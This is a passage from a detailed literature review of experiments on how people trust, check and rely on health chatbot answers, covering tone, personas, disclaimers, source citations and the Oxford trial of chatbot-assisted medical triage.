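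It also isn't clear that the follow-up questions people didn't ask would have helped. In a smaller preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT itself on three questions each, one of which was about either health or law. Participants then revisited the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

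Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, as one would hope from an explanation, but barely changed acceptance of wrong answers, which was 54.2% without a trace and 54.0% with one. These results are less alarming than their abstract, which concludes that traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". An argument for the answer did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group had only 25 people, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgements and could be off by 10 points or more. None of the differences on wrong answers is large enough to rely on.

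Even when Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct verdict, participants were right only 54% to 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and immediate feedback together made people much better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers. But a careful person can solve the puzzles Shaw and Nave used unaided, whereas the exam problems in Palod and colleagues' study were too hard for most participants. Questions about drug interactions are more like the exam problems.

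*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a larger study of displayed reasoning, compared extensive, brief and no reasoning in groups of about 250 people each. Showing reasoning increased trust but crowded out people's unique knowledge. Greater trust alone isn't evidence that people accept more errors, and it would be welcome if it went mainly to right answers.

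These experiments suggest that people accept wrong answers mainly because they can't judge them, and that style has a smaller, additional effect. I expect the same in medicine, but that's an extrapolation.

The NEJM AI study used medical answers but did not compare plain and polished versions of the same content. The experiments that added explanations to identical answers used trivia and exam problems.

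### Errors that readers notice

In the trivia experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The lower acceptance rate may instead reflect the three questions involved, which may have been easier to get right.

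Source links also helped, lowering acceptance of bare wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases when links were provided. Most of the links led to accurate pages, so people who opened them could check Theta's claims.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one piece of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a pictured scene was morally acceptable, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% where it included an invented detail, but only 39.4% where it left out a necessary step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the flawless versions, so the true detection rate for omissions is probably below 39.4%.

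People who reported an error in flawed reasoning trusted the system much less than those who missed it, with average ratings of 1.99 and 3.12 on a scale of 1 to 7. The second figure is close to the 3.23 average for flawless reasoning. The link could run in either direction, because someone who already disagrees with a verdict has more reason to look for faults. Still, the result suggests that fluent writing doesn't lead readers to ignore flaws they have noticed.

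Moral judgements are very different from medical ones, and people probably look harder for errors when asked about them directly than they would at home. But the trouble people had noticing omissions is worrying for health advice. An answer about ibuprofen can leave out the risk to kidneys without contradicting itself or inventing a fact, and readers will notice the omission only if they already know about that risk.

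Lay readers also seem to pick up on medical accuracy. In the NEJM AI study, they rated high-accuracy AI answers above low-accuracy ones on validity, trustworthiness, completeness and willingness to follow the advice, though the differences were small, such as 95% against 87% for validity. In an experiment on chatbot tone, Denecke and Gabarron likewise found that accuracy predicted trust.

Outside the laboratory, there is little evidence on how cautious chatbot users are. The survey by Yun and Bickmore found low rates of cross-checking and of following advice, but it included only 63 chatbot users. Among similar users, the true rate of cross-checking could be from about 11% to 30%, and the rate of following advice from about 36% to 60%. Respondents' trust and their ratings of information quality also varied little between chatbots, search engines and other online sources, so the survey shows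 no sign that fluent prose gives chatbots a large advantage in trust.

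## Confident and tentative wording: experiments on tone

Consumer chatbots rarely sound unsure, even when their answers are poor. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Open published their audit in April 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm. Telegraph India reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly").

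BMJ Group's press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes the chatbots' answers, including the problematic ones, as consistently confident and certain, with few caveats or disclaimers. Meta AI declined two questions, one on anabolic steroids and one on alternative cancer treatments. The other chatbots answered every question.

Tiller and colleagues wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, on subjects where it is already common, so the 49.6% figure is not an error rate for ordinary health questions. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The models were also old. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*.

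The finding about tone is more useful here because it fits Jaidka and Cai's point that a chatbot's cues give no independent information about accuracy. The audit also shows that confident answers can be hard to read. Every chatbot's answers scored as "difficult" on a standard readability test, at a level suited to a college graduate. Research on processing fluency therefore gives no reason to expect these answers to be especially convincing. But Tiller and colleagues studied only the chatbots, so their audit can't show whether the confident tone made anyone less careful.

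### Fifteen answers about common symptoms

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge a chatbot's replies to 15 questions. The questions were about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Eight were worded confidently and seven tentatively, and seven of the 15 included a disclaimer. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each reply was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

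Age, gender, self-rated health literacy and previous use of chatbots for medical advice were not significantly associated with trust. Inaccuracy lowered trust by about 2 points on that scale, but between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the reply, judged an inaccurate reply to be accurate. The most convincing of the five inaccurate replies attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water.

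Averaging the published results for the 15 replies gives a rough picture of how tone and accuracy related to people's judgements.

| Type of reply | Number of replies | Judged accurate | Sounded confident (1–7) | Would follow (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 74% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 76% | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 17% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
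| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 31% | 4.1 | 3.7 |

For accurate replies, tone made almost no difference to any of the three judgements. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that people perceived the chatbot as confident however it phrased its advice. This fits the accurate replies, but the inaccurate ones scored only about 4 for confidence, the midpoint of the scale, whatever their wording. Perceived confidence thus depended more on whether a reply was accurate than on whether it was hedged. People who doubt an answer may also rate it as less confident, in which case confidence ratings partly measure whether people agree with the answer.

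Participants believed the tentative inaccurate replies nearly twice as often as the confident ones, which seems to contradict the common claim about confidence. But the replies also differed in content. One of the confident ones told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", a sweeping claim that is easy to doubt. "Probably just eye strain" is a weaker claim and sounds more like something a doctor might say. A hedge could therefore make a wrong answer more believable, though two replies are far too few to establish this.

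Denecke and Gabarron's design can't separate tone from content. Each health problem had only one inaccurate reply, so nobody judged the same mistake in both a confident and a tentative version. An AI tool wrote all the conversations from a single prompt, and the researchers did not check that readers would notice the intended difference in tone. Everyone saw the replies in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later ratings. The researchers decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician or checking clinical guidelines.

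Their statistical tests of tone are also inconclusive. For each reply, they compared how confident it sounded with how willing people were to follow it. This shows whether people would follow advice that sounds confident, but it doesn't compare confident replies with tentative ones. By contrast, according to one summary of participants' written comments, words such as "probably" and "maybe" reduced people's confidence in the advice. However, two language models summarised the comments, and no human coder checked their work.

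The result on disclaimers was mixed. Among the seven replies with a disclaimer, the share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7%. The highest figure was for the inaccurate heartburn reply, which few people believed, and the lowest was for an accurate reply about a rash. The content of the replies probably explains more of this range than the disclaimers do. A comparison with the replies that had no disclaimer would help, but the published percentages for those replies are inconsistent. The disclaimers also varied in wording and strength, from a general note that the advice did not replace a professional opinion to a statement that an AI cannot diagnose.

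### Saying "I'm not sure"

An earlier experiment provides better evidence that tentative wording can matter, because the researchers assigned the wording at random. Kim, Liao and colleagues, who presented the work at the FAccT computing conference in 2024, had participants answer medical questions, some with an AI's answers and some without. All could consult other sources. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right.

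In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), who built on this experiment, note that people with access to the AI still checked other sources less and did worse than people without it. Searching the web made participants less likely to agree blindly and improved their accuracy, but not enough to close the gap. Yazan and colleagues also point out that the 2024 study relied on people's own reports of whether they had searched and did not examine underreliance.

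The two sets of results on tentative wording are compatible. "I'm not sure, but..." explicitly expresses doubt about the whole answer, whereas the only hedge in Denecke and Gabarron's headache reply was the word "probably", followed by plain instructions. Readers could easily miss a hedge like that, or take it as ordinary politeness. The 2024 experiment also had the stronger design, so it deserves more weight on whether wording can change behaviour at all.

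Adding "I'm not sure" to every answer could help users in an experiment but not in a health chatbot, because the benefit depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase made users reject 10 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. In an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, users would reject 5 more wrong answers and 2.5 more right ones for every 100 they read, so their accuracy would improve. In a product where only 5 in 100 answers are wrong, they would reject 0.5 more wrong answers and 4.75 more right ones, so the phrase would help only if accepting a wrong answer were much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

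Hedging is more useful when it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling when a model was right if its wording matched its internal confidence. Users may also stop noticing a phrase they see in every reply, although neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

Later work has not tested first-person doubt as directly. Denecke and Gabarron also studied tentative wording, but with a weaker design. Yazan and colleagues again let people search while they consulted a chatbot, but varied its warmth instead of its uncertainty.

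### Who the chatbot speaks as

The role a chatbot adopts can also raise or lower its credibility. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) tested this with 61 community health workers, called ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan, India. ASHAs are local women who support maternal and newborn health and connect households with public health services.

The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same basic advice in different voices. One was neutral, and another reported what most ASHAs in the area did. A friendly one told stories about a named fellow worker, and an official one cited the state health department. Each worker saw four answers and said whether she would follow the advice. Two answers concerned routine matters, such as when to give a vaccine, and two concerned situations where the official rule was hard to apply,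 such as a family that resisted a hospital birth. Across the study, about half the answers were wrong. In a separate task, the workers compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

| Chatbot's voice | Wrong advice accepted: routine | Wrong advice accepted: difficult | Right advice accepted: routine | Right advice accepted: difficult | Times preferred, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
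| Neutral | 55.6% | 53.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 22 |
| What most ASHAs do | 57.1% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 71.4% | 36 |
| Friendly fellow worker | 90.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 93.8% | 53 |
| Health department | 9.1% | 7.1% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 11 |

On routine questions, the workers accepted 90% of the friendly chatbot's wrong advice and 9.1% of the official-sounding one's. These percentages imply very small counts, about 18 of 20 and 1 of 11, but the gap is large and appeared again on the difficult questions. The workers accepted around nine in ten of the official-sounding chatbot's correct answers, so its tone did not simply make them reject more advice.

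Here, the authoritative voice seems to have prompted questions rather than discouraged them. One worker told the researchers she already knew the right answer, and the official style made her slow down and compare. Another said that when the friendly version described something she did every day, she gave it "just a quick yes". On difficult questions, some workers treated a colleague's supposed experience as evidence. One had never heard of the false vaccination rule she was shown, but because another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice, she assumed it was an update she had missed.

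Another explanation has less to do with tone. When the official chatbot was wrong, it attributed a false rule to a health department whose rules the workers had learned in training. In the hospital birth example, it claimed that under official guidelines, ASHAs should not insist if the family refused. The friendly chatbot claimed only that a colleague had stopped counselling a family that resisted, which could well be true. The change of voice therefore also changed the claim itself, and made the official version's errors easier to recognise.

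Either way, the result is hard to apply to patients. The workers had about 15 years' experience on average, so when they slowed down, they could compare the advice with what they already knew. A patient who slows down over an unfamiliar drug warning may have no such knowledge, and might simply obey an official-sounding chatbot. The workers' relationship with the health department may also have affected their reactions. Some described scoldings from supervisors, and one felt that the official chatbot "was checking me instead of helping me". Patients who expect no such judgement might react differently.

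The experiment varied the apparent source of the advice, not how certain the wording sounded, and none of the published examples was hedged. The answers were also static images, and "yes, I would follow this" is a statement of intention, although the researchers call it a behavioural measure.

The workers chose the friendly chatbot in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the official one in 11. A company that picked its chatbot's personality based on user preference would have chosen the one whose mistakes these workers almost always accepted.

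### Warmth and voice

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a friendly tone. They gave 199 people six difficult general-knowledge questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, along with a chatbot's answer to each. The answer was wrong half the time. One group saw neutral answers, while the other saw the same answers rewritten by a chatbot in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, use a web search button or open any other site, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

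People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, with estimated odds of agreement about twice as high. Warmth also increased agreement with right answers by almost the same amount, though this effect just missed statistical significance. The simplest explanation is that warmth made people somewhat more agreeable in general, although Yazan and colleagues present the result as an effect on overreliance. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not significantly reduce the share of questions people answered correctly. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

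Warmth had no significant effect on checking. The two groups were about equally likely to question the chatbot, consult another AI tool or open an ordinary website. Whether the chatbot's answer was right did not affect checking either. Checking depended instead on the person, as 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, though the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

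Participants probably checked more than they would at home, because they all had a search button beside the chatbot and knew that the extension was recording their visits. The questions also had no personal stakes. Still, these results suggest that changing an answer's style may not get people who never check to start checking.

A human-sounding voice had even less effect in an experiment on self-diagnosis. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence. An AI voice then either agreed with their choice or recommended another, and they decided again. One voice sounded human, with audible breaths and hesitations, while the other was flat and mechanical. The advice was otherwise the same.

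Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but this was another case where a difference in trust did not lead to a measurable difference in reliance. The estimate of the voice's effect on changes of diagnosis was very imprecise because so few people changed their minds after the AI agreed, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

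Whether an AI agrees with users may affect their scrutiny more than its tone does. When the AI agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, and they took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their final choice. When it disagreed, their average confidence barely changed, and they took an average of 6.0 seconds. A user who asks "is this just a pulled muscle?" and is told "yes" may therefore become more confident without checking anything.

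Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they can't say whether the changes made people more or less accurate. The 45.7% also doesn't mean that nearly half of users would abandon a correct belief about their own body. Most participants came from the researchers' extended personal networks, 85% were under 35, and they were all judging invented patients.

### Which wording has changed what people do

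Wording can persuade for reasons that have little to do with tone. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed conversations with two chatbots that made the same diagnosis to 100 adults in Bangalore. One chatbot then recommended treatment that followed clinical guidelines, and the other recommended common local overtreatment, such as antibiotics for a cold. Most people preferred the overtreatment. Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice when another 100 people saw it with an extra sentence about the customary treatment, for example that antibiotics are for bacterial infections and not for the common cold. The researchers recruited the two groups one after the other and asked only which advice people would accept, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised test of behaviour. Still, it suggests that people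 can reject a fluent, correct answer because it conflicts with the care they are used to, and that addressing the conflict may help.

The best evidence that tentative wording changes behaviour comes from the 2024 experiment, in which people agreed less with an AI and answered medical questions more accurately when it explicitly expressed doubt in the first person. Experienced Indian health workers said they would follow almost all of an AI's wrong advice when it had a friendly persona, but rejected almost all of it when the persona was official. Online participants answering general-knowledge questions agreed with wrong answers more often when the AI was warm, but did not check measurably less.

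These experiments do not show that confident wording alone makes patients check answers less. The ordinary hedges in Denecke and Gabarron's replies had no clear effect, and the study's design could not have isolated one. Participants were also judging other people's symptoms, answering set questions or considering advice for their work. Somebody worried about their own chest pain might notice a chatbot's hedges more readily, or might want reassurance so much that they overlook them.

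## Warnings and source links: do they make users check?

Consumer chatbots usually show a standard warning below the chat box, such as "AI can make mistakes", and many also link to sources. The answer still reads just as fluently, so these features help only if they lead users to check it or rely on it more selectively.

### A disclaimer compared with risk cards

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better than the standard one. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group of 116 people saw only the warning "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards about the risks of language models. Each card had the name of a risk, a brief explanation, a sample health conversation and a note on what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one sample, a user said they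 and their partner were thinking of starting a family, and the chatbot assumed the partner was a husband. After a five-second delay, participants rated how important the risk was and said whether they had already known about it. They wrote a short reflection at the end of the set.

Of the four card groups, two saw cards on the general risks of language models and two saw cards on risks specific to health. One group in each pair also saw cards on why models make mistakes, for example because they generate text from probabilities and can't reliably trace a statement to its source.

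All 500 people then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, an arthritic knee and healthy eating. ChatGPT had written the replies in January 2026, and the researchers left them unedited.

Participants rated 11 statements about trust on a five-point scale, including "I would not hesitate to use the information they supplied me". Average trust was 3.13 with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with the cards. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = −0.45). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the cards would be less trusting about 62% of the time.

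Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (*d* = −0.26), but this may be because they described more worrying risks, not because of the health framing. The two sets came from different published lists of risks, and the researchers had already turned the general examples into health conversations. Explaining why models make mistakes had no clear effect on trust (*p* = 0.071).

The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health questions. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. This result fits participants' written reflections, in which many concluded they should be cautious and verify important information but rarely explained what they would verify or how.

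### Differences between people and tasks

Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge of AI with a two-question quiz. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew the least about language models trusted them the most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust more among low scorers, bringing it closer to the level of high scorers. Only high scorers became more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence fell most among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking.

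These comparisons were exploratory, and the paper reports 15 of them in one place and 10 in another. Only the result linking AI knowledge to confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. A fall in confidence also may not be bad, since someone who was wrongly sure about when to trust a chatbot may be better off with some doubt.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using AI and ordinary web search for five kinds of task. The table shows how much the cards reduced their preference for AI over search.

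| Task | Change in preference for AI (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
| Therapeutic mental health support | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 |
| Healthy lifestyle guidance | −0.11 | −0.30 to +0.09 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to +0.14 |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant in the researchers' main test. For companionship, people preferred AI over search whether or not they had seen the cards. Zhou and colleagues plausibly suggest that warnings about factual errors matter less to someone who mainly wants company. But the intervals overlap a lot, so the experiment doesn't show that the cards worked better for medical questions than for companionship.

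### Why lower trust is not better scrutiny

The researchers planted no errors in the scripted replies, and they recorded attitudes rather than whether people checked or followed the advice. The prediabetes reply explained the term and suggested discussing the result at the next appointment, so a reader who dismissed it because of the cards would have rejected reasonable advice. The fall in trust could mean that people had become better at spotting wrong answers or that they had become suspicious of every answer. One participant did conclude that AI "can not be trusted".

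The experiment also can't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect, because every group saw either the disclaimer or the cards. People rated their trust soon after working through the cards about AI failures, which few users would finish in a real app. Zhou and colleagues showed the cards once and did not test how long the effect lasts.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate the steps between a warning and a better decision. Users have to doubt the answer, check it, find the error and change what they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of users doubt a wrong answer, half of them check it, half of the checks reveal the error, and 80% of the people who find the error change their plans. Checking then protects 8 users in 100. If a warning raises the share who doubt the answer to 60% and changes nothing else,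 checking protects 12. Even a large change in attitude does little if most people who doubt an answer never find the error. (The calculation leaves out users who reject the answer without checking, who will also reject some right ones.)

Most studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review measured reliance but not doubt or checking. In one exception, Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot and logged how 77 people worked with the chatbot. Several habits distinguished the most reliant users, including accepting misinformation even after hesitating over it.

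General warnings did poorly in the review. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students took about as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods. Bo and colleagues found that a permanent disclaimer could reduce overreliance on AI advice in logic and estimation problems, but it generally did not make people better at choosing when to follow that advice.

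Denecke and Gabarron found mixed results for disclaimers, and Atlassian's "Early Draft" label came with a request for feedback, so neither settles whether a warning works by itself.

Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors. A health chatbot might apply this by displaying a note beside advice on a painkiller that the advice doesn't account for other medicines the user takes. The user can act on that immediately, whereas "AI can make mistakes" doesn't indicate which part of the answer to check.

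### What a source link can establish

A link at least gives users something to check. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026), it raises three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation and intended action. Suppose a chatbot recommends an ordinary dose of ibuprofen and links to a page on adult doses. The page may be real and the dose correct, but that doesn't help much if the user takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the page doesn't mention such drugs.

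Stanford researchers built SourceCheckup to measure how often the sources AI models cite support their medical claims. In *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024), they describe testing five models on 1,200 questions. The questions drew on the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, a physicians' reference called UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. SourceCheckup split each answer into statements and used GPT-4 to compare them with the cited sources. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

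The best model was a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering. About 30% of its statements still weren't supported by any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Its sources were real but often didn't match the claim. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator but cited a source that covered only the newer type. With the other four models, a significant share of the web addresses didn't exist.

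Results were worst for the Reddit questions, which are probably the closest to what people ask a consumer chatbot. Sources fully supported only 30% of the GPT-4 search model's answers to these questions.

These models are now old, but newer products still have trouble citing sources that fully support their claims. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compares ChatGPT's answers to the same patient questions in 2024 and 2026. The quality of its sources improved, but the change in how many fully supported its claims was smaller and not statistically significant.

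In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test, on the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with marking criteria written by physicians. An automated classifier classified 47.1% of the cited statements they could check as supported. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (margin of error 45% to 69%). In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

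Google's overviews are a different product, and the questions and classifier also differed, so these figures don't show that citations have become worse since 2024.

An unsupported statement isn't necessarily wrong, either. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how it scored against the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no sources scored about the same as those with sources. This is partly because checking links can't reveal what an overview left out, and missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost. Errors by the automated graders would also have obscured any relationship. A user who opens a link and finds no support for a statement therefore still doesn't know whether the advice is wrong.

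A chatbot may also cite a page without opening it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that, in tests on general questions, models often answered using only the short extracts in search results. They misrepresented their sources in 6.4% of those answers, compared with 2.3% when they opened a page and cited it.

### Do links prompt checking or end it?

Peng and Feng argue that links can make users check less. Opening a source takes time, and the user may run into a paywall, a foreign language or technical writing. They suggest that when checking is this difficult, citations may work as "a stopping cue rather than an invitation to inspect evidence", because the user sees that sources exist and looks no further.

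In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random, so some of the effect must come from their presence alone. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found that the sources were poor, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

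How much people trust an answer doesn't show whether they check it, though. In Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, source links made people less likely to accept wrong answers that came without an explanation, which counts against a strong version of the argument. But those links mostly led to accurate pages. If a product's sources often fail to support its claims, links may reassure users just as much but be less likely to help them correct an error.

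To test the argument directly, researchers would have to show people the same wrong health answer with and without links, and record whether they looked anywhere else. Peng and Feng report no such test. They call their work a conceptual analysis and state that neither their model nor the measures and risk levels they propose "have been empirically validated". They hypothesize that linking each claim to its own source will help users more than a list of sources at the end. This seems likely, since users wouldn't have to search several pages for one fact.

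According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link that opens at the relevant sentence might meet that condition for a simple fact about a drug, but it's much less likely to for a question that depends on the patient's history.

### Making users answer first

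Cognitive forcing requires users to put in some effort. The interface might withhold the AI's recommendation for a while, or require users to give their own judgement before they see it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts before they act on a first impression. Users who have already written down an answer can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

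In one-off decisions, forcing has reduced uncritical acceptance of AI recommendations more reliably than explanations have. The forcing experiment closest to consumer health in Blanchard and colleagues' review is by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants made nutrition decisions with an AI that sometimes gave wrong suggestions, which is still fairly different from deciding whether a symptom needs a doctor.

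The benefit doesn't always appear. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A company may most want to reach these people. People like this also had the largest drop in confidence after Zhou and colleagues' risk cards.

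The forcing designs that reduced overreliance the most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A hospital can require its staff to use a checklist, but a consumer who dislikes the extra step can easily switch to a chatbot without one.

A lay user's first guess may not be much of a safeguard. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' participants all chose a diagnosis before hearing the AI's, yet they often gave it up when the AI disagreed. Since nobody heard the AI first, this doesn't show whether committing to a choice helped. Participants also grew more confident when the AI agreed with them, so asking users to guess first could leave them more certain of a mistake that the chatbot shares.

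Delaying an answer could harm users with urgent symptoms. Someone who describes crushing chest pain should immediately see advice to call an ambulance, without first being asked to guess the cause. A product that withholds answers to make users think first would therefore have to recognise emergencies before deciding whether to withhold one.

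## Missing information in live conversations: the Oxford trial

Most experiments on reliance give people a finished answer to judge. Real users have to describe their problem first, and the answer depends on what they include. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested the whole process, from a person's first message to their decision about where to seek care. The Oxford-led team preregistered the experiment with human participants and later added tests of the models alone.

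### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke with bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have. A condition counted as relevant if at least one of the four listed it.

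Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and was deliberately written with more detail than the task required. Participants therefore had to work out what mattered, as real patients do.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searched the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Naming one relevant condition was enough to score as correct. Most people completed two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

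### People with and without a chatbot

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Every group of people using the same models scored below 34.5% on conditions and below 44.2% on courses of action.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
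| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% (±6.2) | 67.0% (±6.1) | 73.2% (±5.7) | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included one. Chatbot users were clearly worse on this outcome, although the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both outcomes. The control group may have done better partly because anyone who looks up symptoms on the NHS website lands on pages with condition names at the top.

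The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action, which matters more for a patient's safety. Across the trial, 43.0% of answers were right (±2.0 points), compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five points in either direction. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the patient needed.

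This measure is strict, so choosing the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance was as wrong as staying at home. The models also made errors of their own. If people had described every scenario perfectly and done exactly what the model advised, they would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

### What participants left out and what the models got wrong

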